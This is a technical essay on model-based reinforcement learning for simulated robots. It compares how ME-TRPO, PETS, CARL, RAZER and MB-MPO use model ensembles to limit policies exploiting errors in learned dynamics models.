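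The run is weaker evidence of how the ensemble helps. Going from several networks to one removes both the random switching and the vote, so the loss could come from either change. The published plot also shows only the one-network version. A matching plot for five members would have shown directly how much the ensemble narrows the gap between predicted and real return. Kurutach and colleagues instead show that returns rise with more members, which is good evidence that the ensemble is useful but only indirect evidence about exploitation.

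### What the vote can miss

Testing a policy on the same single network it was trained on tends to repeat that network's errors. An ensemble reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If only one or two of five models have an error, a policy that exploits it fails on the other models and so fails the test overall. If four or all five have the error, the policy can pass.

Suppose the dataset contains no strides longer than a certain length, and all five networks predict that the robot's speed keeps rising linearly with stride length beyond that point. A policy that lengthens its stride will then appear to improve under all five, whether or not the real robot would go faster.

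ME-TRPO also uses the same $K$ networks for training the policy and for the vote, so a policy that exploits those networks can still pass. A stricter version would keep a few members out of the rollouts and use them only for the vote. These held-out members would at least catch exploits that depend on the particular weights of the training members, but they would still share any error that comes from the data.

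The next round of real data can correct some of these failures. By then, a round of policy training has been wasted and a bad policy has run for 3,000 real steps, which matters little in MuJoCo but perhaps a lot on an expensive robot. If the error comes from missing inputs, such as the contact information that ME-TRPO leaves out for four robots, more data may not remove it.

An experiment by Clavera and colleagues gives some idea of what a shared error can do. They ran ME-TRPO on Half Cheetah with an ensemble of five models. In every iteration, they drew a separate bias for each model at random between 0 and a maximum $b_{\max}$, then added it and a little noise to that model's predicted states. ME-TRPO completely failed to learn a policy at both $b_{\max} = 0.5$ and $b_{\max} = 1$.

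The biases differed between members but were never negative. At $b_{\max} = 0.5$ they average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the part that all members share is larger than the part on which they disagree. Averaging over members can reduce only the second part. However, a constant bias in every prediction is cruder than the errors a trained network makes, and it can ruin the simulation even if the policy doesn't exploit it. The experiment therefore shows that an ensemble doesn't protect ME-TRPO from a large shared bias, but it doesn't show that bad policies passed the vote.

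### Stopping on the true return was not best

Kurutach and colleagues tested the vote by swapping it for five other stopping rules and leaving the rest of the method, with five members, unchanged:

- stop according to the policy's true return in the real environment;
- stop according to the average return in the training rollouts;
- stop according to the return that one network predicts;
- always stop after 5 updates;
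- always stop after 50 updates.

The vote performed well in all the environments tested. A fixed number of updates also worked well if the number was right, but it had to be tuned for each task. "Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization" lists the lack of such a setting as an advantage of the vote. This is a bit generous, since the vote has a threshold of 70%, an interval of 5 updates and a tolerance of 25. It is fairer to say that one choice of these values worked across tasks.

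Surprisingly, the rule that used the true return was not the best, although errors in the networks can't affect that measure and the rule should have done at least as well as any vote. Kurutach and colleagues explain that it was too cautious. It ended rounds too early for the policy to explore, so the real data lacked variety and the networks trained on it were poor.

If this explanation is right, a moderate amount of exploitation is useful during training. A policy trained slightly too long on the learned models tries movements that the networks predict wrongly, and its failures in the real environment supply the transitions needed to correct them. The stopping rule that best protects the policy in each round would then not be the best one for the whole run. But the explanation is an interpretation of learning curves, and a rule that stopped early for any other reason might have done just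 as badly. Kurutach and colleagues suggest that future work could use the ensemble to deliberately steer the policy towards states where the members disagree and collect data there.

Later work on ME-TRPO supports the idea that the timing of data collection matters. Zhang, Clavera and colleagues (*Asynchronous Methods for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) tested a version that adds a real rollout after every few policy updates instead of waiting for the end of the round. It learned from fewer real steps than the original on Half Cheetah and Walker2d (a two-legged walker), and they attribute this to more varied data.

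They also tested a version that alternates between training the networks and training the policy, so the policy never trains for long on one fixed set of networks. This version also learned from fewer real steps on both robots. Zhang and colleagues conclude that alternating keeps the policy from overfitting to the models' flaws. This is plausible, since a changing error should be harder to exploit, but they measured learning speed and not the gap between predicted and real return.

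Their full method runs data collection, model training and policy training in parallel. The policy learner repeatedly takes one gradient step and fetches the newest networks until the run ends. Because there are no training rounds, no vote is needed to decide when to stop one. The parallel method generally needed fewer real steps than the sequential versions on four simulated robots. The vote therefore looks like a good solution to a problem caused by training in rounds, and other schedules can avoid much of that problem.

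### The comparison with model-free methods

Kurutach and colleagues' main result is that ME-TRPO performs as well as the best model-free methods with about 100 times less real data. They compared it on six tasks with three model-free methods, TRPO, PPO and DDPG, and with SVG, an earlier method that also learns a dynamics model. SVG did worse than the model-free methods. The model-free TRPO runs used 50 million real steps, in 1,000 iterations of 50,000 each, and PPO used 10 million.

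The tasks were easier to model than their names suggest. The table lists them with the time that ME-TRPO took on each.

| Task | Steps per episode | What the reward measures | Running time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 200 | Speed, minus effort | 10 |
| Snake | 200 | Speed, minus effort | 17 |
| Hopper | 100 | Speed, minus effort and penalties for a low body or extreme states | 51 |
| Half Cheetah | 100 | Speed, minus effort | 29 |
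| Ant | 100 | Speed, minus effort, plus 0.05 for each step upright | 110 |
| Humanoid | 100 | Distance of the head from a height of 1.5, and effort | 101 |

Most of the standard versions run for up to 1,000 steps. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) points out that shorter episodes simplify the modelling problem. Cutting the episode to 100 steps removes most of the opportunity for small errors to grow. The model-free methods ran on the same short episodes, but they gain much less from the change because they don't use simulated rollouts.

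Some of the rewards also differ from the usual ones. For Hopper, Kurutach and colleagues replaced the rule that ends an episode after a fall with a penalty that grows smoothly as the body sinks. The Humanoid reward does not include speed. The published formula adds the effort to the squared distance between the head and its target height, so it must be a cost. The robot only has to keep its head up for 100 steps, which is much easier than the running task that "Humanoid" usually refers to. The system is still high-dimensional, and Kurutach and colleagues say that learning to balance it purely in a learned simulator was new at the time.

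ME-TRPO also used the exact reward formula to compute the reward of simulated states, while the model-free methods only received the reward as a number after each real step. Assuming access to the formula is reasonable for a robot whose designer wrote the reward. PPO and DDPG ran mostly with default settings, so tuning them might have narrowed the gap a little.

None of this plausibly explains a 100-fold difference in data. The claim of equal final performance is less secure. Ignasi Clavera and colleagues ran ME-TRPO on six tasks, including Half Cheetah, Hopper and Ant, with episodes of 200 steps instead of the original 100. They found that it settled on suboptimal policies in the complex tasks. They were promoting MB-MPO as the better method, but Clavera and Pieter Abbeel had also co-written the ME-TRPO paper, so inexperience with ME-TRPO is unlikely to explain the poor result. More likely,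 the longer rollouts gave the networks' errors more time to accumulate.

### Days of computing for hours of experience

ME-TRPO saves real data but requires a great deal of computation. Kurutach and colleagues used one NVIDIA K80 graphics processor, and their runs took from 10 hours for Swimmer to four and a half days for Ant. Most of this time went into training the dynamics models, because every iteration trains all $K$ of them on a growing dataset. The models don't depend on each other, so several processors could train them at the same time.

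Zhang and colleagues consider such running times a serious obstacle for robotics, partly because these methods have many sensitive settings and each attempt to tune one takes days. Their parallel scheme reduces the running time to the time needed to collect the real data. With it, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk within 60 minutes, counted at the speed of a real robot, while the sequential version took more than ten times as long.

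Hardware has since improved for both model-free and model-based methods. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared the performance of PPO and TD-MPC2, a recent model-based method, over elapsed time. PPO collected experience from 2,048 simulated environments at once and often reached high returns first, despite needing more data. TD-MPC2 ran in its default configuration, with less parallelism, so the result reflects common practice more than the algorithms themselves. Still, saving real steps is worth little when the environment is a fast simulator such as MuJoCo. ME-TRPO's trade makes sense for a physical robot, where steps are slow and falls can cause damage, but Kurutach and colleagues did not test it on one.

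## PETS: planning with particles spread over the ensemble

PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling) uses model predictive control, planning again before every action instead of training a policy. The controller of Nagabandi and colleagues also plans this way, but Chua and colleagues replace its single deterministic network with five probabilistic ones and use a better search.

PETS uses planning because it is simple to implement, needs no gradients and doesn't require the length of the task in advance. The PETS paper also reports an attempt to train a policy by sending gradients through the same ensemble. This did not produce an effective algorithm, and the paper suggests that the gradients became chaotic.

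### One planning step

PETS collects its first trial with random actions and retrains the ensemble on all the data before each later trial. Within a trial, every real step works like this:

1. Draw a batch of candidate action sequences from a normal distribution. Each sequence is as long as the planning horizon.
2. For each candidate, start 20 particles at the robot's current state.
3. Assign one of the five members to each particle. The member outputs a mean and a variance for the next state, and the particle moves to a state drawn at random from that bell curve. Repeat up to the horizon.
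4. Score the candidate by the rewards of its particles.
5. Refit the normal distribution to the best-scoring candidates, and return to step 1 for a few more rounds.
6. Execute the first action of the resulting plan, store the transition and start again from the new state.

With $P = 20$ particles and a horizon of $T$, the score of an action sequence is

$$\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+T} \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} r(s^p_\tau, a_\tau)$$

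Adding up each particle's rewards first and then averaging gives the same number, so the score is the mean return of the 20 particles.

Steps 1 and 5 are the *cross-entropy method*. If most of the best candidates in the first round begin with a hard push, most candidates in the second round will begin with a similar push. To test the search separately from the learned model, Chua and colleagues planned with MuJoCo's true dynamics on Half Cheetah. Five rounds of 500 candidates clearly beat 2,500 candidates drawn at random. The method is still common. For example, *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) uses 15 rounds of 300 candidates and refits to the best 10.

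Planning this way takes a lot of computation. *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2025) ran PETS on Half Cheetah with a horizon of 30 steps, 2,500 candidates and 20 particles per candidate. Choosing a single action therefore took 1.5 million one-step predictions. Chua and colleagues would want that action within 50 milliseconds on a real robot.

A better search also finds the model's errors more reliably, because later rounds sample candidates close to those that scored highest earlier, including any whose scores were overestimated. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the same tendency in newer planners, where the optimiser keeps returning to action sequences that the learned model's error makes look better than they are.

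Suppose the predicted return of every plan in the search is within $\varepsilon$ of its true return. The chosen plan is then at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one available, because the model can underestimate the best plan's return by $\varepsilon$ and overestimate the chosen plan's by $\varepsilon$. This guarantee depends on the largest error among the plans, so a single badly overrated plan can lead to a poor choice even if the model is accurate on average. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that the largest gap between predicted and true cost bounds a planner's loss in the same way.

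### Particles that switch members and particles that don't

Chua and colleagues define two ways of assigning ensemble members to particles. Under *TS1*, each particle draws a new member at every step, as in ME-TRPO. Under *TS∞*, each particle keeps its member for the whole rollout. The argument for TS∞ is that the real dynamics, though unknown, don't change from step to step, so the member a particle follows shouldn't change either.

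The choice between TS1 and TS∞ affects how quickly the particles drift apart. In the earlier example, five members predict forward velocities of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8. The distance covered is the sum of the velocities over all steps. If the members disagree in this way at every step, a particle that follows the fastest member under TS∞ moves 0.2 further than the average each time, so the variance due to disagreement grows with the square of the number of steps. Under TS1, fast and slow steps mostly cancel, so this variance grows only in proportion to the number of steps, as the variance due to noise does.

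| Steps ahead | Variance from noise | From disagreement, TS1 | From disagreement, TS∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 12.5 |

After 25 steps, disagreement between ensemble members makes up 91% of the total variance under TS∞ and 29% under TS1. Members of a real ensemble don't differ by the same amount at every step, so the real gap between the two methods is probably smaller.

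TS∞ also makes it possible to separate the two kinds of uncertainty at any point in a rollout. When the particles are grouped by member, the average variance within the groups estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance of the groups' averages estimates the epistemic part. With four particles per member, the averages are noisy, so the epistemic estimate at the first step of the example would be about 0.03 instead of 0.02.

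Grouping particles by member doesn't work under TS1, because after a few steps each particle has passed through several members. RAZER, the planner in *Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes et al., 2023), instead rolls the mean prediction forward alongside the particles and measures how much the members' outputs differ at that mean prediction at each step. It estimates the aleatoric part from the variances that the networks predict for the particles.

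PETS uses none of these estimates when it plans. Chua and colleagues suggest that the epistemic part could direct exploration, but leave this to future work.

### Why distant rewards count for less

The spread of the particles can still affect the plan. Suppose a push of the hind leg 20 steps ahead adds 1 to the cheetah's speed if the foot is on the ground and subtracts 1 if it is in the air. If the foot is on the ground in all 20 particles, the push adds 1 to the score. If the particles have drifted to different points in the stride and only 12 have the foot on the ground, the push adds (12 − 8)/20 = 0.2. If the particles are evenly divided, the push adds nothing, and the search ranks plans by their earlier steps.

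Chua and colleagues use this effect to explain how PETS copes with a long horizon. A short horizon makes a planner ignore later consequences, while a long one makes it rely on poor predictions. On Half Cheetah, they varied the horizon after different amounts of training, with five repeats. Planners with probabilistic propagation were robust when the horizon was too long, but deterministic planners performed poorly. A single deterministic trajectory gives the reward at step 20 as much weight as the reward at step 1, however unreliable the prediction has become.

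The spread of the particles limits exploitation late in a rollout, because an error there raises the plan's predicted return by its full amount only if most of the particles reach the state where it occurs. The spread gives little protection in the first few steps, when the particles are still close together. It also fails if an action changes every particle's reward by the same amount, as when all ensemble members predict that a harder push adds the same speed from any state.

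The horizon experiment covers only one task. It also can't show that disagreement between the ensemble's models caused the result, because random draws from a single probabilistic network also spread the particles apart.

Too much spread among the particles may also be harmful. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning by Integrating Dropout Uncertainty* (2023) examined single rollouts of PETS on an inverted pendulum and on Half Cheetah with added disturbances. The predicted standard deviation grew rapidly over the horizon, and the paper attributes heavily biased predictions and unreliable action sequences to this growth. The method it proposes filters out the aleatoric noise during propagation. The evidence is modest, since it consists of two case studies from a paper proposing a competing method. But if noise scatters the particles immediately, the planner effectively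 has a very short horizon.

### Four tasks in under 100 trials

Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four MuJoCo tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, reaching and pushing with a simulated seven-joint robot arm, and running with Half Cheetah. PETS learned each in under 100 trials or 100,000 steps. Every task except the cart-pole uses steps of 0.01 seconds, so 100,000 steps are about 17 minutes of robot time.

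PETS matched the final performance of PPO on all four tasks. On Half Cheetah, it needed 8 times fewer samples than soft actor-critic (SAC), a more data-efficient model-free method, and 125 times fewer than PPO. Its final performance was also far above that of the planner of Nagabandi and colleagues. A Gaussian-process planner did slightly better on the cart-pole but was too slow to run on the other three tasks.

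The learning curves plot the best reward each run had reached so far, averaged over ten runs. Chua and colleagues did this for visual clarity, but such a curve can never fall. If a run scores 5,000 once and then 1,000 in each of the next ten trials, it still counts as 5,000 in the average. The curves would therefore not show the drop in reward if a planner learned the task and later exploited an error in the retrained networks.

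The measure also makes a merely noisy run look better than it is. If returns fluctuate around a fixed level, the best of 100 trials is about 2.5 standard deviations above that level, for the same reason that the best of 100 worthless policies looked good. PPO runs many more trials, so its curve should be inflated at least as much if it plots the same measure. The large savings in data are therefore probably real, but the curves show little about how stable PETS is.

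Other groups had difficulty reproducing the original PETS results. *MBRL-Lib* (2021), which presents a software library for model-based methods, leaves out a direct comparison because the gap was so large. *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* reports a return of 5,394 ± 1,441 for the standard PETS ensemble on Half Cheetah, which is a wide spread.

### How the particles move matters less than the model

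Chua and colleagues also compared ways of carrying predictions through a rollout:

| Method | How the next state is chosen |
|---|---|
| Mean prediction | Move a single particle to the average prediction |
| Moment matching | Fit one bell curve to the predictions for all particles and members, then draw every particle from it |
| Distribution sampling | For each particle, fit a bell curve to the members' predictions and draw from it |
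| TS1 | For each particle, draw from the prediction of a member chosen anew |
| TS∞ | For each particle, draw from the prediction of its fixed member |

Moment matching, which is close to what PILCO does, discards the shape of the distribution. If the robot is upright in half the particles and on the ground in the other half, the fitted bell curve puts many of them in between, where no real robot would be. TS1 and TS∞ preserve the two groups. Chua and colleagues found moment matching competitive on low-dimensional tasks but unreliable on harder ones such as Half Cheetah.

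Otherwise, the more advanced propagation methods improved performance only slightly. The choice of model mattered more, and ensembles of probabilistic networks performed best on every task except the cart-pole.

With the same ensemble, a planner that uses the mean prediction, and so has no spread, did nearly as well as one that spreads particles. This casts doubt on the idea that spreading particles is what guards against exploitation. One likely reason for the result is that the mean planner still averages the five members at every step, so one member's overestimate counts for only a fifth. If so, most of the benefit comes from averaging the networks' errors, and the particles add less.

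The case for particles is stronger in noisy environments. When Chua and colleagues added random noise to the cart-pole's actions, with a standard deviation of 10% of the action range, consistent performance generally required an ensemble with some form of uncertainty propagation. The horizon experiment also supports using particles. The method of propagating them may matter little on nearly deterministic tasks with a well-chosen horizon, and more in other settings.

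### Where averaging is not enough

Re-planning also gives PETS some protection that ME-TRPO lacks. Model errors can build up only over the planning horizon, and a plan that exploits an error controls only one action unless the next search finds the same error. However, PETS doesn't retrain its networks within a trial. If the robot stays in a similar state, the next search will probably overrate the same movement, and the planner can repeat its mistake until the trial ends.

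The mean return also hides rare disasters. If a movement makes the robot fall in 5% of cases, the chance that none of 20 particles falls is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, so the movement often looks safe. If the risk is 20%, about 1% of candidates would show no fall, which is about 6 in a batch of 500. The search favours these lucky candidates. This is the best-of-100 problem again, with sampling luck in place of model error. Later rounds draw fresh particles, which corrects for some of this luck.

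Vlastelica and colleagues show the effect in a small maze called BridgeMaze, where a cube has to cross a bridge over lava. The shortest bridge is exposed to random gusts of wind. They compared two planners that used the same model, trained on data from every part of the maze. The planner that averaged over particles, as PETS does, sometimes attempted the windy bridge and reached the goal in 58% of runs. The other, RAZER, subtracts a penalty for predicted noise and reached the goal in up to 96% of runs. With a very large penalty, RAZER became so cautious that the cube moved only slowly.

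A similar failure occurred on a version of Half Cheetah with random disturbances at high speed. The averaging planner accounted for the danger only if one of its particles happened to fail, so the cheetah accelerated, lost its balance and ended up slower than it was with RAZER. These failures come from real randomness rather than model errors, so they aren't exploitation in the strict sense, but they confirm that PETS has no built-in risk aversion.

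### Adding caution to the same planner

*CARL* is a cautious planner built on PETS. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, designed it for robots that train in many simulated environments and then have to work in an unfamiliar one. One version changes only the score. With $N$ particles whose returns are $r^i$, and a caution level $\gamma$ between 0 and 100, it is

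$$R_\gamma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i:\, r^i \le v_{100-\gamma}} r^i$$

Here $v_{100-\gamma}$ is the return below which $100-\gamma$ percent of the particles fall. At $\gamma = 0$, the score is the same as in PETS. The experiments used $\gamma = 50$, which counts only the worst half of the particles.

The earlier example of exploits in a five-member ensemble shows how this could help. Suppose each member simulates four particles and keeps them throughout. An ordinary gait returns 10 in every member, and each exploit has a true return of 4.

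| Plan | Mean of all 20 particles | Mean of the worst 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gait | 10 | 10 |
| Exploit worth 50 in one member | 13.2 | 4 |
| Exploit worth 20 in three members | 13.6 | 7.2 |
| Exploit worth 20 in all five | 20 | 20 |

The worst-half score rules out the exploit that appears in one member and the one that appears in three, but not the one that appears in all five. Under TS1, every particle would use the faulty members at some point, so the worst half would be less informative.

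CARL's other version requires labels that mark catastrophic states during training. It learns to predict such states and subtracts a penalty based on the share of members that predict one. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues compared both versions with the ordinary averaging planner, after giving all of them the same training and letting them continue to learn in the new environment:

- **Cart-pole:** on the longest pole, about three times the maximum training length, both cautious versions scored clearly higher than the averaging planner.
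- **Half Cheetah with a disabled front foot:** the version with catastrophe labels scored around 1,400, the averaging planner nearly 1,200 and the worst-half version 750.
- **Driving:** with a car twice as wide as any in training, only the version with catastrophe labels managed to turn the corner.
- **Rotating two balls in a robotic hand:** the worst-half version dropped the balls more often than the averaging planner at every ball size. PETS couldn't solve this task, so all three used a different planner as their base.

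Caution based on return alone was therefore unreliable, and most of CARL's success came from extra information about what counts as a catastrophe. The reported rewards are again the best reached so far. The tests measured adaptation to a changed environment, so they don't show whether either version reduces exploitation of model errors.

Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, came closer to testing that. They subtract a penalty for the variance of the particles under TS∞, scaled so that later steps don't dominate. Setting the penalty to zero reduces the method to PETS. They took random cart-pole data, removed every transition with the pole leaning more than 6° to one side, trained the networks on the rest, and then planned without further training.

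The penalty reduced the time the pole spent in the missing region, which suggests the particles' spread identified unfamiliar states reasonably well. But the penalty also lowered the real reward. If exploitation had been seriously harming the ordinary planner, avoiding unfamiliar states should have raised the reward. On this small task, the networks apparently extrapolated well enough for unfamiliar states to be worth visiting. The result is an average over only three runs.

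Caution can also hinder learning, because a planner that penalised disagreement from the start would avoid the states where its model most needs data. RAZER adds a bonus for epistemic uncertainty while it collects data, and penalises only aleatoric uncertainty. In BridgeMaze, the averaging planner found one route and kept collecting data along it, while RAZER explored much more of the maze. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) describes a controller for buildings that also begins by seeking the states where its ensemble's predictions vary most. It makes more sense to reward disagreement while mistakes do little harm, and to penalise it once they could do serious harm.

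Recent work keeps the particles but replaces the average with stricter rules. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) move particles through a bootstrapped ensemble with TS1 and also learn a function that estimates how safe each state is. Their planner treats an action sequence as unsafe if even one particle violates the safety condition, and replaces the actions up to that point with ones that passed. If five attempts find no safe sequence, the planner ignores the task and tries only to regain safety.

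The method did better than its baselines in simulated driving and navigation. Its mathematical guarantee holds for the real system only if the safety margin exceeds the model's error. Kaypak and colleagues train the safety function to leave a margin on the recorded data, but a search can still find errors outside that data that are larger than the margin.

Other planners use different warning signs. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) trains a separate network to reconstruct familiar states and penalises a plan for every predicted state it reconstructs badly. This could catch an unfamiliar state on which all members of an ensemble agree. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) penalises disagreement among an ensemble of networks that estimate the future reward at the end of a plan. It treats that disagreement as a rough proxy for the error, not a calibrated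 estimate.

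## MB-MPO: training a policy to adapt to each model

Caution lowered the real reward of some planners built on PETS. Clavera and colleagues similarly object that a single policy trained across a whole ensemble tends to become over-conservative, because it has to perform well in every member.

Suppose the members disagree about how well the cheetah's feet grip during a long stride, so some predict a fast run and others a fall. A single policy that does well in all of them has to take short strides, even if the feet grip well on the real ground. MB-MPO (model-based meta-policy optimisation) instead looks for a policy that can adapt to each member with one small update, taking long strides for the members that predict good grip and short strides for the others.

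Clavera and colleagues also argue that an accurate dynamics model can be far more complex than a good policy. Pouring water into a cup takes a fairly simple movement, but predicting how the water flows is hard. They therefore wanted a method that depends less on accurate models.

The criticism of over-caution applies more to EPOpt, which trains on the worst cases, than to ME-TRPO, which maximises average predicted return and can favour a risky policy if a few ensemble members predict a large enough return for it. Over-caution, exploitation or the build-up of errors over long rollouts could each explain why ME-TRPO settled on suboptimal policies in the complex tasks.

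### Each member as a task

Meta-learning methods train on many related tasks so that a new task needs little further training. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, which does this by searching for good initial weights. For each training task, MAML takes one or a few gradient steps from the shared initial weights and measures how well the updated network performs. It then changes the initial weights to improve that performance. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the task-specific update the inner loop and the change to the initial weights the outer loop.

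MB-MPO treats each member of the ensemble as one task. The reward function is the same in all of them, and only the dynamics differ. If $J_k(\theta)$ is the return that member $k$ predicts for a policy with weights $\theta$, the objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k(\theta'_k), \qquad \theta'_k = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J_k(\theta)$$

The inner step, of size $\alpha$, produces a separate adapted policy $\theta'_k$ for each member. With $\alpha = 0$, the objective is the plain average over the ensemble.

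For a small step, a first-order expansion shows what adaptation adds to the plain average. Taking a step of size $\alpha$ along the gradient $g_k = \nabla_\theta J_k(\theta)$ raises member $k$'s predicted return by about $\alpha \|g_k\|^2$, so the objective is roughly

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k J_k(\theta) \;+\; \alpha\left(\|\bar g\|^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \|g_k - \bar g\|^2\right)$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient. The last term is large when the members disagree about which change would improve the policy. MB-MPO therefore gives a small bonus to policies on which the members' gradients differ, whereas the cautious planners subtract a penalty for disagreement. If all members are identical, the last term vanishes.

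MAML usually has many more tasks to learn from than MB-MPO does. Finn and colleagues assume a large or even infinite set of tasks and normally test on new tasks from the same set. MB-MPO trains on the five models in its ensemble, and its new task is the real environment, which is not guaranteed to resemble them.

### One iteration

1. Collect 4,000 real steps (20 episodes of 200) with the adapted policies. In the first iteration, use random actions instead.
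2. Train all five networks on the accumulated data, starting from their previous weights.
3. For each member, simulate trajectories with the shared policy and take one policy-gradient step on them. This gives five adapted policies.
4. Simulate new trajectories in each member with the policy adapted to it.
5. Use TRPO to change the shared policy so that the average return of the adapted policies rises.
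6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, by default 30 times, and go back to step 1.

Steps 3 and 4 need separate simulations because a policy gradient requires data from the policy it will change or evaluate. In ordinary meta-learning, both sets of trajectories would come from the environment. MB-MPO instead simulates 100,000 transitions for the policy updates, so the second set adds only computing time. The inner step size is $\alpha = 0.001$, and TRPO's limit on the KL divergence is 0.01, the same as in ME-TRPO.

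Step 5 has to account for how changing $\theta$ affects the inner step. Finn and colleagues describe this as a gradient through a gradient, and it involves second derivatives. Clavera and colleagues approximate the computationally demanding part numerically.

According to *MAME* (2019), the usual MAML gradient also ignores how the shared policy's choice of trajectories affects the quality of the adaptation step, a problem that the later method ProMP addresses. MB-MPO builds on MAML and probably inherits this flaw. The harm may be limited because these tasks give a reward at every step and simulated data are easy to generate, so the shared policy needs little exploration to find informative trajectories.

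MB-MPO doesn't use a vote to end a round. In tests on Half Cheetah, more policy updates per round helped up to a point, but 60 could make the policy settle early on a suboptimal behaviour. Clavera and colleagues suspect that the policy's random variation shrinks too quickly, so it stops exploring. More updates on the same five networks also give the policy more opportunity to exploit them, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

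### Two models that want different policies

Suppose a policy has one parameter, $x$, and two ensemble members predict returns of $-(x-1)^2$ and $-0.25(x+1)^2$. The first predicted return peaks at $x = 1$ and the second at $x = -1$, but the first drops four times as much for the same distance from its peak. The average of the two is highest at $x = 0.6$, much closer to the first member's peak.

MB-MPO adds an inner gradient step, here with $\alpha = 0.25$. The first member's gradient is $-2(x-1)$, so the step covers half the distance to 1. The second member's gradient is $-0.5(x+1)$, so the step covers only an eighth of the distance to −1. After adaptation, the returns are $-0.25(x-1)^2$ and about $-0.19(x+1)^2$, and their average is highest at $x \approx 0.13$.

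| Objective | Best $x$ | Adapted to each member | Average return before adapting | Average return after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.60 | 0.80 and 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.27 |
| MB-MPO | 0.13 | 0.57 and −0.01 | −0.54 | −0.22 |

The steeper member has less influence on the shared policy because adaptation corrects most of its loss. This could limit exploitation when the steepness comes from an error, because the policy adapted to that member moves towards the error while the shared policy stays further from it than under a plain average.

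However, this depends on the shape of the predicted return. Both returns in the example level off near their maximum. If a member predicts a return that grows as $x^2$, the same inner step multiplies $x$ by 1.5 and the return by 2.25, and the member's pull on the shared policy becomes 2.25 times as strong. An exploit whose predicted return rises at an increasing rate, such as a robot appearing to gain more speed from each further increase in effort, would therefore pull the shared policy more strongly than under a plain average.

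The table also shows that, before adapting, MB-MPO's choice of $x$ has a lower average return than the plain choice, −0.54 against −0.40. This matters because the algorithm outputs the shared policy at the end, and Clavera and colleagues report that policy's returns before any adaptation, so their scores contain no benefit from adapting to the real environment. Any gain must come from what the inner step does during training, such as changing each member's influence on the policy or varying the real data.

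"Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization" lists quick fine-tuning in the real environment as an advantage of the method, but none of its experiments tests this. The inner step may also have a smaller effect in practice than in the example. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the best $x$ would be 0.599, hardly different from 0.6, although the effect on a real policy depends on how large its gradients are.

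### Using exploitation to collect data

Each adapted policy has shifted towards behaviour that gets high predicted reward under its ensemble member, even where the prediction is wrong. If the third member overestimates the speed of a hopping movement, the policy adapted to it will hop a little more than the others. Its episodes in the real environment then contain the transitions needed to correct that error.

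Clavera and colleagues call this tailored data collection. It improved performance by 12% on Half Cheetah and 11% on Walker2d compared with collecting all the real data with the shared policy. This fits what Kurutach and colleagues suspected about ME-TRPO, that ending its rounds too early left the networks with poor data. MB-MPO is designed to collect some of those useful failures, while the shared policy stays closer to what the members have in common.

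They argue that ME-TRPO can't do this because it trains a single policy for all members. But ME-TRPO does vary its data by adding noise to the actions and the policy's weights. A fairer test would have compared the adapted policies with random perturbations of the same size. Without that comparison, the 12% and 11% may come from having five different policies, whether or not their differences expose errors.

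### Disagreement and policy change in two dimensions

Clavera and colleagues expected adaptation to change the policy most in states where the members disagree. They tested this on a task in which a point starts anywhere in a square from −2 to 2 in both coordinates and has to reach the centre. Each action moves the point by up to 0.1 in each coordinate, the reward is minus the squared distance from the centre, and an episode lasts 30 steps. Even from a corner, a good policy gets the point to the centre in about 20 steps and keeps it there, so most of the data comes from around the centre.

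After 50 iterations, they mapped the standard deviation of the members' predictions over the square, along with the average KL divergence between the shared policy and the adapted ones. Both were higher away from the centre, and they report a strong positive correlation between the two that held throughout training and with different settings. Creager (2020) notes in seminar slides on MB-MPO that the policy changes most in states far from the goal, which are rare in the data.

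The maps support the idea but don't show that disagreement causes the larger policy changes, because distance from the centre could increase both. The inner step changes one set of weights, and the same change in weights can alter a network's output more when the inputs are large, so the policy could change more near the edges even if the members agreed there. A better test would place the gap in the data near the centre and check whether the largest policy changes moved there too.

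### Biased models

The main test of robustness uses deliberately biased models, and ME-TRPO failed it completely on Half Cheetah at maximum biases of 0.5 and 1. Clavera and colleagues ran the same test on MB-MPO, with episodes of 100 steps. MB-MPO still learned to run forward at both levels and did better than ME-TRPO throughout.

This is a clear advantage over ME-TRPO, though moving forward at all is a low standard for Half Cheetah. The advantage is also weak evidence about model exploitation, for two reasons.

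One is that each member's bias changes in every iteration. A trained network tends to repeat its mistakes, as Kurutach and colleagues found, and a policy can adjust to a repeated mistake over many updates. In the corruption test, a policy that exploits one member's bias loses the benefit when the next iteration begins. Redrawing the biases resembles the random variation of simulators in EPOpt, which makes it harder for a policy to fit any one simulator. Part of the bias persists across iterations, because the bias is never negative.

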